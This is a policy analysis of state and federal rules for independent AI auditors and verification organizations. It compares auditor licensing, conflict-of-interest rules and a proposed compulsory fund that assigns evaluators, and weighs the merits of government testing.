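### California and Connecticut approve auditors

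In September 2026, California enacted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate those who check AI but do not require developers to use them. Both became law on the same day, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency can designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems or developers. Applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. According to an analysis written for the California Assembly before the bill's final passage, IVOs would check compliance with state law or with an advanced safety standard. CIO Dive reported in September 2026 that AB 1405 creates a register that AI auditors must join by 2029 and sets standards for independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier version of AB 1405 also let the public report misconduct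 by auditors, which would be a useful safeguard because a supervisor cannot watch every audit.

Illinois requires an audit but does not vet the auditor, whereas California vets auditors but leaves audits voluntary. The two laws could work together, because Illinois accepts any auditor that is competent and has no financial interest in the developer. If the Illinois attorney general announced that a California designation would count as good evidence of competence, developers would have a reason to hire designated IVOs. The value of the designation would then depend on how strictly California tests their independence.

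Connecticut's HB 5222, from May 2026, set up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against the state's own risk standards. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case.

This reward gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a favourable report more valuable. Suppose a maker of hiring software expects a discrimination claim for $20 million, and a good report would cut its chance of losing from 50% to 40%. The report is then worth $2 million to the company, far more than an evaluator's likely fee. If the company can choose among the five IVOs, it has a strong incentive to look for the most lenient. Because there are only five, the state's Department of Consumer Protection can at least compare their results and investigate one that never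 fails anybody.

An Ohio bill would offer a voluntary licence to independent verification organisations (IVOs). The state could revoke the licence if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Each IVO would choose which risks to assess, so the public would need to check which risks a favourable report left out.

### Federal bills and the White House accord

Members of Congress have proposed making AI developers undergo assessment by licensed assessors. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would require audits of frontier models twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Department of Commerce that tests AI models, would license the independent verification organizations (IVOs). The FRONTIER AI Act of July would require licensed IVOs to assess very large frontier developers every six months.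 Its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), so IVOs would have few federal requirements to check against. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

The June draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Without some protection, small evaluators might be unable to get insurance, and one large claim could put them out of business. But the draft would also protect IVOs from claims over ordinary carelessness, which is what French courts held against TÜV Rheinland in the PIP cases. EU law, by contrast, requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance. A cap on damages would be a better compromise, because careless IVOs would still be liable up to the cap.

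Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so a company may hire its auditor before those standards are set. Kalkar and colleagues object that the accord endorses self-regulation and may devalue independent verification. The companies could answer part of this criticism by publishing their contracts with the auditors.

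| | DSA Article 37 | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Connecticut pilot | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, yearly | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | No | By promise only |
| Who chooses and pays? | The platform | The developer | The client | Presumably the client, from the state's list | The company |
| Which ties are out? | Related services for 12 months before and after, more than ten years in a row, fees by result | Financial interests, fees by result | The IVO must show independence | The state vets the IVOs | No legal rule |
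| Who checks the auditor? | No licensing body | No licensing body | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection | No licensing body |
| What if the company breaks the rule? | Fine of up to 6% of turnover | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No duty to break | No duty to break | No legal penalty |

### Disclosure, cooling-off periods and standard terms

All of these laws let the company choose its auditor. Brundage and colleagues also propose keeping a market of competing private auditors, but with rules that make it harder for developers to exploit. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

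Suppose a developer wants an audit of its safeguards against biological weapons. One firm asks for 60 days and a version of the model without its safety filters. Another asks for 30 days, and a third would accept two weeks with the public product. Today the developer can hire the third and advertise an independent audit. Standard terms that guaranteed every auditor the same minimum time and access would remove this option. The developer could still prefer a firm with a reputation for mild conclusions, because standard terms would not make auditors judge the evidence in the same way.

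The two-way cooling-off period addresses both an auditor's loyalty to a former employer and their hopes of joining a future one. Article 37 of the DSA restricts what the audit firm may sell after an audit, but not where its staff may go to work. A waiting period would have kept METR's evaluator from joining Anthropic soon after the November assessment, which would have removed much of the reason to worry about the evaluator's talks about a job there.

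Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The new body would write standards for the government to approve and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would fill the largest gap in the DSA and the Illinois law.

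The proposal is more cautious about how auditors are paid. It calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but none of its eight recommended next steps would change who pays. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more pollution at factories that did not choose or pay them than at factories that did. An inspection body can punish lenient auditors it finds, but auditors will still want the companies they audit to hire them again.

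### A compulsory fund that assigns the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would compel AI companies to pay into a common fund in advance. An oversight body, which need not be part of the government, would decide which IVOs are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, choose an IVO for each evaluation and pay it. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would take part in running the fund.

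Suppose a company called Heron has built an AI tutor for schools. Heron pays a fee based on the expected work. IVOs send the administrator their evaluation plans, each specifying the question, the version of the tutor, the methods and the evidence the IVO will need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects plans with weak methods, staffing or security. It then chooses among the remaining qualified IVOs by comparing prices or by rotation. Heron may object to the chosen IVO only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.

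If Heron refuses to hand over its records of pupils' complaints, an arbitrator decides whether the IVO needs them. The IVO may also report that the evidence was insufficient, so Heron cannot pass by withholding information. The administrator pays the IVO in stages, for example when it has collected its data and when it delivers the final report. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result, nor for finding more faults, since a bounty for faults would bias it towards reporting them.

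Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, retesting and responding to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The oversight body would review a random selection of evaluations, along with the most important ones and any that attracted credible complaints. It could make an IVO redo unsupported work at the IVO's expense and stop giving it new assignments.

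Kalkar and colleagues also suggest mixing test cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling the evaluators which cases are tests. A supervisor could, for instance, send an IVO a model with a planted flaw and check whether the IVO's report identifies it.

The proposal bans IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Under the proposal, individuals also should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate relative hold shares in it.

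#### Precedents for the fund

Each institution that Kalkar and colleagues offer as a model does only part of this. The PCAOB uses compulsory fees to supervise auditors, but listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. American drug companies' fees fund reviewers at the FDA, a public agency, rather than private evaluators. Britain's financial regulator can order a company to pay for an independent review and may appoint the reviewer, but it does not pool the money. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but the board relies on Meta for further funding.

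The Gujarat scheme is the closest precedent, though it assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee. An administrator that compares prices may favor plans with too little testing, because the cheapest plan often has the fewest tests. The committee's quality check reduces this risk. A fixed fee for each type of evaluation would reduce it further, since IVOs would compete only on the quality of their plans.

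### Objections to the fund

The cost looks manageable for large developers. Suppose six of them each need two evaluations a year at $2 million per evaluation, or $24 million in total. If the reserve, training, reporting and administration add another 50%, the fund needs $36 million. Equal shares of $6 million would be 0.03% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 1.2% for one at Illinois's $500 million threshold. Kalkar and colleagues propose a sliding scale based on workload. The scale should also reflect revenue, or the fund would favour the biggest companies.

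These invented figures may understate the cost of administration. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that, under an earlier version of the bill, the state's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year just on enrolling auditors and handling complaints. There is a precedent for making developers pay, as Illinois will charge them their share of the cost of administering its Act.

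Scarce expertise is a more serious difficulty. If there were nine qualified IVOs and six developers, and each IVO had disqualifying ties to four of the developers, an average of six IVOs would be disqualified from assessing each developer. If the fund also made each IVO wait a year after an assignment, the administrator would have only two to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues also want IVOs to assess organizations that only use AI, such as schools and banks, which would multiply the demand.

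They reply that the fund could pay for training and give grants to new entrants, that small IVOs could form consortia, and that the oversight body could designate an IVO for only one kind of work. These measures are sensible but will take years. In the meantime, the administrator could assign the few available experts to the riskiest models. Scarcity is also a problem when developers choose their own IVOs, because the company with the most to hide can hire the friendliest expert first. METR, which refuses developers' money, would have to decide whether money from a compulsory levy is different.

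A fund would also give companies and IVOs a single body to influence. Companies that could no longer choose an evaluator would lobby over who sits on the committee, and IVOs would learn to please the administrator instead of the developer. To limit this, Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms, recusal, published rules, a yearly independent audit and a publicly accountable body that approves the budget. These safeguards work better against favours for one company than against a government that wants the whole system to be lenient. Such a body can also be vulnerable to politics, as the House of Representatives showed in 2025 when it passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB.

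Capture would still be easier to detect than it is now. If the committee gave one lenient IVO half of all assignments, anyone could see that in the published record, whereas a developer's private decision not to invite a strict evaluator does not appear in any such record. Random assignment among qualified IVOs would help further, because there would be little to gain from capturing a committee that does not choose who gets each assignment.

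Speed may be the hardest practical problem. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a model about every two months. If the call for plans, the bids, the committee's decision and the security checks took two weeks each, testing would not begin for eight weeks. By then the developer might have its next model ready, and it would complain, with some justification, that paperwork was delaying a product.

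The administrator could avoid most of this delay by assigning each developer an IVO for a year instead of assigning one for each model. The IVO would pass its security checks once and be ready when a model arrived. The IVO and the developer would have time to become familiar with each other, but the developer could not reward the IVO by renewing its contract. Yearly audits of a whole company, like those in Illinois, would face little delay because the administrator can start months ahead.

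### Testing by governments

A government laboratory would need far fewer conflict of interest rules, because taxpayers can fund it and it does not depend on repeat business. Its staff can also obtain security clearances, which matter for questions such as whether a model helps to build a nuclear weapon, since a private evaluator may not be allowed to know the correct answer. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI already test leading developers' models, mostly under voluntary agreements.

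Two other proposals in Congress would give the government a larger role, according to Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and unlike METR, they would not need the company's permission to stay.

But governments have their own interests. They buy AI for their armed forces and want their own companies to lead the market. The Department of Commerce is supposed to promote American business, and in 2025 it removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute, now called CAISI. A public tester doesn't depend on clients for income, but a minister can overrule it or cut its budget. Limits on public salaries also make it hard for public testers to compete with AI companies for staff.

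Another problem with the federal proposals is that the Department of Commerce would license IVOs while its own centre, CAISI, tests models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that designates IVOs should not carry out evaluations. If CAISI had found a model safe and an IVO then disagreed, the IVO would be criticising the department that controls its licence. Congress could have a separate body license IVOs, and let CAISI do the classified tests and repeat a random sample of the IVOs' evaluations. An IVO chosen by the developer would still have a good reason to be accurate if it knew CAISI might repeat its work.
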